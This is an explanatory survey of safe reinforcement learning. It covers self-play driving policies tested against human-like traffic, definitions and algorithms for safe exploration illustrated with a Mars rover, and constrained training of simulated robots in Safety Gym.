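A car trained against copies of itself may learn conventions that human drivers don't share. If it is rewarded only for arriving safely, it may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Chess doesn't have this problem because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that does well against the best possible opponent will do at least as well against any other. Drivers also need to coordinate, and Cornelisse and colleagues point out that self-play programs for cooperative games such as Hanabi have developed conventions that work poorly with human partners.

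The lane terms in Gigaflow's reward rule out the crudest of these habits. But cars can also form conventions about who goes first, how small a gap is safe to enter or how late to brake, and it is hard to write a reward term for each one.

### The same scenes with different drivers

Self-play policies drive well on unfamiliar roads. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, the cars reached 99.8% of their goals in 10,000 new scenes, and fewer than 0.8% collided or left the road. However, the other moving cars in those scenes were controlled by copies of the same policy.

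In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) kept the scenes the same and changed the other drivers. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. A car scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or doesn't reach its goal. Otherwise it earns up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The table shows the average scores of four drivers in three kinds of traffic.

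| Driver being tested | Self-play traffic | Intelligent Driver Model traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59 | 45 | 37 |
| SMART, which imitates people | 34 | 28 | 38 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 21 | 15 | 12 |

The self-play policy scored 38% lower in replayed human traffic than among copies of itself. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to its training partners. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the Intelligent Driver Model, which isn't trained and so can't overfit, lost 41%. Self-play traffic may be easier to drive in, and replayed cars can't brake for the car being tested. SMART, which learned from human recordings, was the only model that scored higher in replayed human traffic.

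The collision rates are more convincing. At every stage of training, the policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which do react, and this rate did not steadily improve over 100 billion training steps. More of the same training therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

This policy had a fixed reward, so the result doesn't directly apply to Gigaflow, whose random reward weights Distelzweig and colleagues consider effective but computationally demanding. Random weights may not be enough. *CounterPlay* (2026) started from a policy already trained with them for 100 billion steps. In unfamiliar traffic, the policy still hesitated at some junctions until time ran out, and collided at others. *CounterPlay* went back to a point before each failure, searched for a driving style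 that would have avoided it, and trained the policy on that style. This improved the policy's scores in all eight kinds of traffic tested.

### Adding a little human driving

Human recordings can supply the missing conventions. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) introduced a method called human-regularised PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. The method first trains a network to imitate recorded drivers. It then trains a second network through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the first:

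$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here $\tau$ gives the imitator's action probabilities, $\pi$ gives the learner's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator brakes at one kind of junction half the time. The divergence is 1.6 if the learner brakes there 1% of the time, but only 0.02 if it brakes 40% of the time. Like the KL penalty in the merging experiments, this penalty keeps the policy near a base policy by comparing action probabilities.

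The 2024 experiments were small because the simulator was slow. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the idea with 20 billion steps of self-play, and varied how much human driving the imitator learned from. The reward was just +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the result by putting one trained car into each of 10,000 recorded scenes, where all other road users repeated their recorded movements.

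With no human data, the car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. With 30 minutes of human driving, this fell to 0.7%, and 30 hours did no better (0.8%). A model that learned mainly by imitation from 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6%. The remaining collisions were also milder, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars kept longer gaps, gave way more often and took 64 steps to finish a scene instead of 38.

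The narrow road suggests why half an hour is enough. When two conventions earn the same reward, even a weak preference for one can decide which the cars adopt. The imitator can supply that preference without driving well, because self-play teaches the driving. The trained policies drove much better than the imitators they were anchored to.

But the car also left the road more often when trained with 30 minutes of human driving data, in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%. Collisions of any kind, including those it didn't cause, fell from 2.7% to 2.0%. The two rates add up to almost the same total, 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with it. Whether this is safer overall depends on what is beside the road. The policies trained with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of the 200 hardest scenes.

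*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger guide, a large model of human traffic that takes the whole scene as input. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, which compares simulated movements with recorded ones, plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The distance between simulated and recorded paths fell from 12.7 m with plain self-play to 4.1 m with SPACeR.

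SPACeR also rewards each action according to the probability the guide assigns to it, but this reward contributed little. Used alone, it pushes a car towards the most common action every time, whereas real drivers vary. The KL penalty preserves that variety and accounted for most of the gain.

Realistic driving can still be unsafe, and the realism score also has flaws. Chang and colleagues show a simulated car that got a low mark for safely continuing straight ahead, because the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

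### Harder opponents and a rule-based planner

Another remedy is to make the other drivers more varied, as Gigaflow does. This often makes the policy drive worse, even when engineers set it to drive normally. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) calls this loss the diversity tax, and proposes training half the cars to make their neighbours less certain and the other half to drive safely despite this. Of the methods compared that let engineers set the driving style, only this one beat ordinary self-play.

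Random weights also can't produce every kind of road user. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists obey the same equations of motion as its cars. A Gigaflow pedestrian therefore can't step sideways off a kerb. SHRED gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving, rewards and goals.

Distelzweig and colleagues combined their self-play policy with PDM, the rule-based planner in the table. PDM assumes that everyone else will hold their speed for four seconds, tries 15 speeds along the lane and picks the best. It never changes lanes, so it often gets stuck. In the combined system, PDM drives until all 15 options would make the car crash, leave the road or make no progress. The self-play policy then suggests several actions, and the system checks what each would lead to over the next second before choosing one.

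The hybrid scored 74 among self-play cars, 57 among cars using the Intelligent Driver Model and 52 among replayed human drivers, compared with 59, 45 and 37 for the self-play policy alone. Part of this gain may come from the hybrid ranking its possible actions with the same formula that the benchmark uses for grading. The rules raised its scores, but the gap between self-play cars and replayed human drivers remained 22 points, the same as for the self-play policy alone.

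A similar arrangement is in commercial development. Plus (2026), which makes self-driving software for lorries, says it uses self-play to rehearse difficult encounters and then screens every proposed path with fixed collision checks. Its account is promotional and gives no evidence about how much either part helps.

### Practising crashes that recordings lack

The best argument for self-play is that recordings of real driving contain very few accidents. At 40 km/h, the 52 days of driving in Waymo's public dataset would cover about 50,000 km. The American average is one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, so that distance would include about 0.06 crashes. A car trained by self-play crashes constantly at first, but it does so in simulation, where it can learn from every crash without harming anyone. Gigaflow concentrates training on such moments by discarding the roughly 80% of steps in which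 an action turned out much as the network had predicted.

Practice with drivers who react also seems to matter. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars only among replayed human traffic. These cars caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. Training only among replayed traffic can therefore also cause overfitting.

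Other comparisons are mixed. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training one car among other kinds of simulated traffic, even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the gains from its self-play method held up when the cars drove among replayed human traffic and among policies from separate training runs. If the policies in each run had learned their own conventions, policies from different runs should have clashed. The policies could still share a habit that human drivers lack, because the runs used the same reward and simulator.

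These results suggest that self-play is a good way to learn to avoid collisions, and that human data should be used to learn who gives way to whom. They all come from simulation, where the simulated people are either recordings that can't react or formulas that react too simply. Most of these policies also receive an exact list of nearby objects, although *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains from simulated camera views. A real car has to work out what is around it from imperfect sensors, and the Tartu team plans to add hidden objects and detection errors to its training. The team considers its policies' current collision rates too high for real traffic.

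## A rover that must be able to get back, and how unsafe exploration is defined

Cars that learn by self-play in simulation can crash without doing any damage. A rover on Mars has to explore ground that no simulator describes exactly, and nobody can pull it out if it gets stuck. Radio signals from Earth take many minutes to arrive, so the rover also has to make some decisions alone. Researchers have used this example to develop definitions of safe exploration, which differ on which moves are safe.

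Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that exploration is safe if the robot has at least a chosen probability of being able to get back to where it started. They based this on ergodicity. An environment is ergodic if a robot can get from any state to any other, so that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A landscape with a crater is not ergodic if the rover can roll in but can't climb out.

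Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that they learn efficiently, but most of the proofs assume ergodicity. One such algorithm, R-MAX, gives the learner a bonus for trying anything unfamiliar, which can lead the rover to drive into a nearby crater.

Hardly any physical system is perfectly forgiving, so Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level $\delta$. They imagine that someone recalls the rover at a random time $T$. A policy is $\delta$-safe if

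$$P(\text{the rover gets back to base after a recall at time } T)\ge\delta$$

The probability covers both bad luck in the rover's movements and uncertainty about the terrain.

Danger can depend on how often the rover does something, so it isn't enough to mark some places as safe and forbid the rest, though that would be simpler. If a ledge has a 1% chance of crumbling at each crossing, it has a 99% chance of surviving one crossing but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. The existence of a way back also doesn't guarantee that the rover will return. If a valley has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the rover can't tell which is which, it has only an even chance of choosing the way home.

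Planning with an average of all the possible maps fails because it treats repeated attempts as independent. Suppose a ramp is the only way back, and there is an 80% chance that it is shallow enough to climb. In the average map, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get back. But a ramp that is too steep on the first attempt will be too steep on every later one, so the real chance is 80%.

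### A cautious approximation

Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. To prove this, Moldovan and Abbeel construct a map in which unknown yes-or-no facts determine which passages are open. Working out whether the rover has any chance of getting home on this map is equivalent to solving 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle known to be hard.

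They therefore return to the average map, which ordinary planning software can handle, and subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In their terrain tests, the penalty for a move that is possible with probability $p$ is $2p(1-p)$. For the ramp this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. On the average map, the rover needs an average of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 attempts, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting back falls from 1 to 0.6. The estimated risk of being stranded is therefore 40%, twice the real risk of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the estimated chance of getting back never exceeds the true chance, so the rover may refuse acceptable moves but will not accept a plan that fails the test.

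They tested the method in simulation, using height measurements of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover moved between squares 20 m across for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. In the table, the information gained is the reduction in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the rover's height map is.

| Safety level | Information gained | Planning time per step (seconds) |
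|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No safety rule | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The rover without a safety rule learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average map without the penalty did just as badly, even at a level of 0.98. Safety rules usually slow exploration, and the rover gained less information at stricter levels than at looser ones, but on ground with traps it still learned more with a strict rule than with none.

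However, the safety level applies to each new plan, and the rover replans after every step, so a level of 0.98 does not guarantee a 98% chance of safety over a whole mission. If the rover took 100 separate risks of 2%, its chance of being stranded at some point would be $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%.

### Safe, reachable and with a way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduced an algorithm called SafeMDP, which takes less computation and has a safety guarantee that covers the whole run. It needs to be told where each of the rover's moves leads, but not which places are dangerous.

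A made-up grid of five cells shows how it works. A, B, C and D lie in a row. P lies below B at the foot of a ledge, which the rover can drop down but can't climb. Each cell has a firmness from 0 to 10, and the rover sinks in any cell below 3. Its sensor measures the firmness of the cell the rover is in to within 0.5.

1. **A safe start.** The rover needs at least one cell that people already know is safe. Here it is A.
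2. **A smoothness assumption.** Neighbouring cells must have similar firmness. Suppose it changes by at most 2 from one cell to the next. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz condition and write it as $L=2$.
3. **A lower bound for each unvisited cell.** If a visited cell $s'$ has a firmness of at least $l(s')$, then a cell $s$ at distance $d$ has a firmness of at least $l(s')-L\,d$. The rover counts $s$ as safe if this is no lower than the threshold of 3.
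4. **The entry rule.** The rover may enter a cell only if it is safe, can be reached in one step from the cells already approved, and has a way back to them through safe cells.

The sensor reads 8 at A, so A's firmness is at least 7.5. B's firmness must then be at least 5.5, and the rover can drive there and back, so it enters B. The sensor reads 6 there, which again means a firmness of at least 5.5, so C's must be at least 3.5. The rover enters C, where the sensor reads 4. The table shows the rover's information at this point.

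| Cell | Actual firmness | Guaranteed firmness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7.5 | Start |
| B | 6 | 5.5 | Entered |
| C | 4 | 3.5 | Entered |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | Refused: may be too soft |
| P | 6 | 3.5 | Refused: no way back |

P is safe in itself, but the rover couldn't get back out. If there were a ramp from P up to A, the rover would be allowed to enter P. It would stay out of D even if the ground there were firm, because it can't rule out sinking.

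SafeMDP predicts safety in unvisited places with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a margin of error. The margin is small near places the rover has measured and grows with distance. The algorithm looks for safe cells where a good reading could lead it to classify more cells as safe, sends the rover to the one with the largest margin of error, takes a reading and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

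### The crater test

Their test used a smaller area, 120 m by 70 m, at the same Martian coordinates, divided into 1 m cells. It contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. Each version of the rover took up to 525 measurements but stopped at its first unsafe action.

SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Without the check for a way back, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the safety check, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also led to an unsafe move. A version that simply measured wherever it was most uncertain stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area. The rover needed both checks on this terrain, though one map can't show how often each would matter elsewhere.

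The settings in the test were much less cautious than the theorem requires. SafeMDP's margin of error is $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations, and the theorem sets

$$\beta=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

where $B$ limits how rough the terrain can be, $\gamma_t$ is the most that $t$ measurements could reveal about it, and $\delta$ is now the accepted probability of failure. After 100 measurements, with $\delta$ at 5% and $\gamma_t$ at only 1, the margin is more than 360 standard deviations. The rover's typical error in measuring height was 7.5 cm, and 360 times that is 27 m, so it could hardly have approved a single slope. Turchetta and colleagues instead fixed $\beta$ at 2, a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. They state this openly and describe it as aiming for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. The test is good evidence that the entry rule is useful, but the theorem's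 guarantee didn't cover it.

The two Mars papers also differ on how steep a slope the same rover can climb. Moldovan and Abbeel limited climbs to 5 degrees, above which they expected the wheels to slip. Turchetta and colleagues took 30 degrees as the maximum and used 25 to leave a margin. Much of what counts as safe depends on such numbers, which people choose before the algorithm starts.

### Different definitions, different destinations

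García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into two families of methods. The first changes what counts as the best policy, for example by considering the worst possible return, penalising variation in the return, or adding constraints such as a limit on expected harm. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule is one of these constraints. The second changes how the learner explores, by measuring the risk of each action or by using outside knowledge such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice.

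The grid shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the rover can make one more trip to collect a rock sample. C has only a 50% chance of holding a sample worth 10 points. P certainly has a sample worth 4 points. D has a sample worth 30 points, but people estimate a 10% chance that the ground there is too soft and the rover would sink and lose 100 points.

| Destination | Average return | Worst return | Average minus 0.1 × variance | Chance of getting back |
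|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 100% |
| D | 17 | −100 | −135 | 90% |
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Ordinary RL maximises the average return, so it sends the rover to D. The worst-case and variance criteria both choose P, where the rover is permanently stranded, because the reward doesn't account for being stranded. SafeMDP allows only C. Moldovan and Abbeel's definition also excludes D and P at a safety level of 0.95, but at 0.9 it allows D.

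If designers subtracted points for being stranded, the worst-case and variance criteria would reject P, but the designers would have to think of that danger first. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule guards against stranding but can miss other kinds of harm. If the rover crushes a valuable instrument and drives home undamaged, the rule counts the trip as safe unless the designers include the instrument's condition in the state the rover must return to.

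Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an error state, and look for a good policy that keeps this probability below a threshold. If sinking is the only error state, a threshold of 5% rules out D, and the rover chooses C because it has a higher average return than P. A threshold of 20% allows D. García and Fernández point out that the learner has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate this risk, which for a helicopter means repeated crashes. A policy can therefore meet the threshold after training even though the training was dangerous.

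The worst-case criterion can be sensible when the reward is complete. In an example that García and Fernández repeat, one policy earns 311 points on average but only 44 in the worst case, while another always earns 310 (leaving out a small amount that is the same for both). Most people would give up one point to avoid the bad outcome. But the criterion gives an extremely unlikely disaster the same importance as a likely one. A researcher who tested it on a version of the cliff task found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Variance penalises unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, which is why the harmless trip to C scores below the trap.

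### Fatal and near-fatal states

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward is below a set threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition. A state is critical if the learner can still avoid fatal transitions but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

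On the grid, C is critical because the rover could drive from there into D. P is safe under this definition, as long as nothing bad happens to a rover that stays there. If the rover's battery will eventually fail and that counts as fatal, P is supercritical.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simulated gas turbine, where the dangerous states are harder to recognise. More fuel produces more power, but when the fuel setting is above half its maximum, a damaging vibration called humming grows at every step. The fuel setting can change by only 0.05 per step, and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal.

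Their formulas show how badly the current reward can mislead a learner. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 4, the turbine earns 2.66 points, more than twice the best policy's average of 1.17. If the controller cuts the fuel as fast as possible, the next reward is still 1.13, but the one after that is −2.04. Every other choice of actions makes that second reward even lower, so the state is supercritical.

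In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel suggested that different machines need different definitions of unsafe exploration. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble should always be able to get back. A chemical plant experimenting with its settings should keep its expected earnings above a minimum, because it has to stay in production. A learning helicopter could stay within limits that experienced pilots set so that it would still land safely if its controls were shut off. This seems more useful than looking for one correct definition, since the worst outcome is different in each case.

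### No guarantee without prior knowledge

All of these definitions face the same objection. García and Fernández write that a learner can't completely avoid harm in a high-risk environment without some outside knowledge, because it finds out that a state is bad only by reaching it, as in the cliff example. Turchetta and colleagues likewise call guaranteed safety without prior knowledge "an impossible task".

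Suppose there are two possible worlds in which everything the rover has measured is the same, but D is firm in one and soft in the other. Without further knowledge, any rule that sends the rover into D in the first world also sends it there in the second. So a rule that avoids harm in every possible world can never let the rover enter a new cell.

The usual reply is that researchers can state their assumptions and check them. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) notes that its own method and several earlier ones, including those of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Turchetta and colleagues, rely on some form of similarity between situations. On the grid, the assumption is that firmness changes by at most 2 per cell.

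Measurements can sometimes disprove such an assumption. Suppose the designers had set the limit at 0.5. If the rover measures 8 at A and 6 at B, the real values must differ by at least 1 even after allowing for sensor error, so the assumption is wrong and the rover can stop before it reaches D.

But measurements can't confirm the assumption for the next cell. If A, B and C all read 8, the assumed limit of 2 implies a firmness of at least 5.5 at D. The readings fit the assumption, yet D could be a pit of soft sand under a thin crust. Only other evidence, such as geology or radar, could justify ruling that out.

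In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) describe a method that requires upper and lower limits on how the vehicle may respond to its controls, and a limited ability to sense fatal states before reaching them, but not a complete safety map. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated aircraft. Engineers can measure a sensor's range on the ground before the vehicle takes any risks, but it is harder to check in advance how smooth unknown terrain is.

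Stating the assumption explicitly doesn't remove the need for prior knowledge, but it makes a guarantee easier to judge. A geologist can dispute the claim that "the rover is safe if firmness changes by at most 2 per metre", but not a promise that the rover will explore carefully.

### Skidding wheels and unknown bottles

SafeMDP assumes that a move always ends at its intended destination, but a rover's wheels can skid. Suppose the rover sometimes slides sideways on its way from B to C and drops into P. SafeMDP would still approve C because it checks only the intended destination.

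*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to uncertain movement. Every place where a move might end must be safe and have a way back, so the rover would not drive from B to C. Each move along the way back must have some chance of making progress and no chance of leaving the safe area, so the rover can keep trying. If an attempt works 35% of the time and otherwise leaves the rover somewhere equally safe, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

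They compared their method with a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that heads for a chosen goal but does not account for skidding. To make the comparison fairer, they let the 2019 method check its next planned position and replan if that position looked unsafe.

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover on a grid, 80 runs | Older method | 35% | 65% |
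| | New method | 100% | 0% |
| Rover with continuous positions, 425 runs per method | Older method | 42% | 50% |
| | New method | 70% | 7% |
| | New method, relaxing its caution when stuck | 88% | 10% |
| Arm pushing past bottles, 55 runs | Older method, adapted for objects | 36% | 51% |
| | New method, assuming less randomness | 82% | 4% |
| | New method, assuming more randomness | 76% | 0% |

The perfect result on the grid is impressive because the rover moved as intended only 35% of the time. But the method was given the exact probabilities of skidding, and in the continuous test the noise it assumed almost matched the real noise. A real rover on unfamiliar sand would have to estimate these values, and if the estimates were too low, its moves would appear safer than they were.

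The continuous version also drops the guarantee of a way back, because tracking all the safe positions would take too much computation. About 23% of its runs neither reached the goal nor broke the safety limit. Relaxing the margin of error whenever the rover ran out of approved targets reduced that share to about 2%, but unsafe runs rose from 29 to 42.

In the bottle test, a robot arm had to cross a table by pushing aside containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping one by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe. The method learned how each container responded to pushes. It used the arm's position relative to the container, so earlier readings remained useful after the container moved.

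Shinde and colleagues repeated the task with a real arm and Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. The arm crossed two arrangements of cans without tipping any too far. They compared it only with an arm that moved straight to the goal and knocked cans over, so the test shows that the method can run on hardware but not how often it would fail. The method also doesn't account for cans pushing against each other. With several objects, it can't guarantee a way back, because the safe area can shrink as the cans move.

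## Simulated robots that train under a limit on accidents

The Mars rover's algorithms check the safety of each move, which requires knowing a good deal about the terrain. Researchers who train neural networks often use a looser requirement, a limit on how often accidents may happen. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making such limits the standard approach to safe exploration. They built Safety Gym to compare algorithms designed to stay within them.

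### Robots, hazards and a separate count of cost

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point slides around a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press whichever button is lit, or push a box to a target. It is supposed to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, moving objects called gremlins, and circles on the floor that mark dangerous areas. Each combination of robot and task comes in a sparse and a crowded version, which makes 18 tests. The layout changes at every attempt, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

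Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, the simulator gives the learner a reward for progress and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is touching or doing something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise.

Ray and colleagues measure accidents separately from the reward because a designer who subtracts accidents from the reward must choose the size of the penalty before training, without being able to calculate the accident rate it will produce. If the penalty is too small, the robot is reckless. If it is too large, the robot may learn nothing, like the cars that never left their parking space. Choosing an acceptable number of accidents is easier. A separate measure of accidents may also be reusable, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

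Critics reply that this only moves the problem to the cost function, because whoever writes it may leave something out. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can contain mistakes and suggest learning the functions from human judgements, as other researchers have done with rewards.

### A price that rises until the robot complies

Written out, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

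where $J_r$ is the average return, $J_c$ is the average total cost of an attempt and $d$ is the limit. The mathematical name for a task with such limits is a constrained Markov decision process. Ray and colleagues set $d$ to 25, so on average a robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps doing something unsafe.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price, $\lambda$, for each unit of cost. The policy learns to maximise $J_r-\lambda J_c$, and after each batch of attempts the algorithm changes the price. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the change as

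$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+K(J_c-d)\big)$$

where $K$ sets how fast the price moves. The price goes up while the robot exceeds the limit and down while it is below. OpenAI compares it to a fine for collisions that engineers adjust until a car meets the required collision rate. A car that stays parked has no collisions, so its fine keeps falling, which should eventually make driving worthwhile again.

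Suppose a shortcut through a danger zone gains the robot 5 points and takes 10 unsafe steps. The shortcut raises its total score as long as the penalty per unsafe step is below 0.5. In this example, the limit is 25 unsafe steps, $K$ is 0.01 and the penalty starts at zero. The counts of unsafe steps in this table are made up.

| Batch | Price during the batch | Average cost | Change in price | New price |
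|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65 | 0.01 × 40 = +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 85 | 0.01 × 60 = +0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 45 | 0.01 × 20 = +0.2 | 1.2 |

In the second batch, the robot has already exceeded the limit and the penalty for each accident has gone up, but the shortcut still earns more reward than it loses in penalties. The robot is also getting better at reaching goals, so it takes the shortcut more often and has more accidents. By the third batch, the penalty is high enough to outweigh the shortcut's benefit, but the policy changes only a little at each update, so the number of accidents is still above the limit.

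The penalty on each unit of cost then stays high for too long. If the cost drops to 5 in the fourth batch, the penalty falls only from 1.2 to 1.0. After four such batches it reaches 0.4, the shortcut becomes worthwhile again, and the cost climbs. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or swings like this in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. They also point out that proofs that the method works have assumed that the penalty changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies during training.

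A larger $K$ makes the penalty react sooner. In one task with Doggo, Stooke and colleagues made $K$ 100 times larger, which removed the swings in the accident rate. But the penalty jumped between extremes, and the robot earned less reward.

Their remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary penalty for each accident depends only on the accumulated excess over the limit, so they add one term that depends on the current excess and another that responds when accidents are increasing. In the example, adding 0.02 for each unit of current excess would bring the penalty to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 after the first batch, so the shortcut would immediately no longer be worthwhile. In Safety Gym, the first term damped most of the swings while keeping returns high. The second could prevent the initial overshoot because it raises the penalty before the robot reaches the limit.

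### How the algorithms compared

Ray and colleagues tested two ordinary algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017. CPO recalculates how strongly to penalise cost at every update, instead of carrying a penalty weight over from the previous one. It does this using an estimate of how a small change in the policy will affect cost, and is meant to stay within the limit throughout training.

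The table gives averages over the 18 tests as a percentage of PPO's result. The middle column includes only cost above the limit, and the last column includes all cost from the first step of training onward.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TRPO | 109 | 113 | 100 |
| CPO | 78 | 59 | 65 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian price | 24 | 3 | 25 |
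| TRPO with a Lagrangian price | 33 | 2 | 27 |

The Lagrangian robots came close to the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but stayed well above the limit in almost every test. This reversed the 2017 result, in which CPO had done better. Ray and colleagues attribute the reversal to errors in CPO's estimates, which matter more in harder tasks. They also left out a failure predictor that the 2017 version had used, tuned every algorithm by hand and ran each test only three times, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. However, the gap in accidents at the end of training is too large for these choices to explain easily.

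The results differed greatly between robots, which the averages don't show. With a Lagrangian penalty, TRPO earned 57% of ordinary PPO's return on the Point tests but only 5% on Doggo's, and the Lagrangian version of PPO earned no return with Doggo. Point could learn to avoid hazards, and Doggo could learn to walk when accidents were not limited, but none of the algorithms taught Doggo to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

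### Accidents on the way to a safe policy

By the definition used in these tests, a run would be successful if the robot averaged exactly 25 unsafe steps per attempt throughout training. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps each, so at that rate each would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained ten times as long and would take 2.5 million.

A robot's final policy can also be safer than the training that produced it. For example, one robot might average 100 unsafe steps per attempt for its first 2,000 attempts and 20 for the next 8,000, for a total of 360,000. Another might average 25 throughout its 10,000 attempts, for a total of 250,000. The first robot would look safer if only the final policies were compared, although it took 110,000 more unsafe steps during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark studies compare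 only how much reward the final policy earns and how unsafe it is.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost over the whole of training as well. They include cost within the limit, because an unsafe step does the same harm whether or not the robot has reached the limit. Stooke and colleagues add up only the cost above the limit, so the robot that averaged 25 would get a perfect score. Neither total shows when the accidents happened. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a robot whose cost swings wildly can have the same total as one whose cost is steady.

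An average limit also allows rare, severe failures. A robot that spends all 1,000 steps of one attempt in 40 inside a danger zone, and none in the other 39, averages 25 unsafe steps per attempt. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder version of this in Safety Gym tests with Point and Car. CPO and TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty both reduced unsafe behaviour on average, but individual attempts still regularly exceeded the limit. In another experiment, with a simulated double pendulum, policies met the average limit by acting safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others.

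The method gives each attempt its own budget. The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, so the robot can learn to take fewer risks as the budget shrinks. Once the budget is used up, a fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. If that penalty were infinite, the best policy would never exceed the budget, provided that staying within it is possible. In practice the penalty has to be finite, and very large values made training less reliable.

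In the Safety Gym tests, only a few attempts exceeded the accident limit. Most earned about as much reward as those using a Lagrangian penalty, but in a few the robot seems to have put safety ahead of the task, which lowered the average. Sootla and colleagues say the method does not address accidents during training.

### Predicting failure before acting

PPO and TRPO discard their data after each update. Ray and colleagues point out that agents trained this way have to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. They expected better results from methods that keep past data or learn a model of the world.

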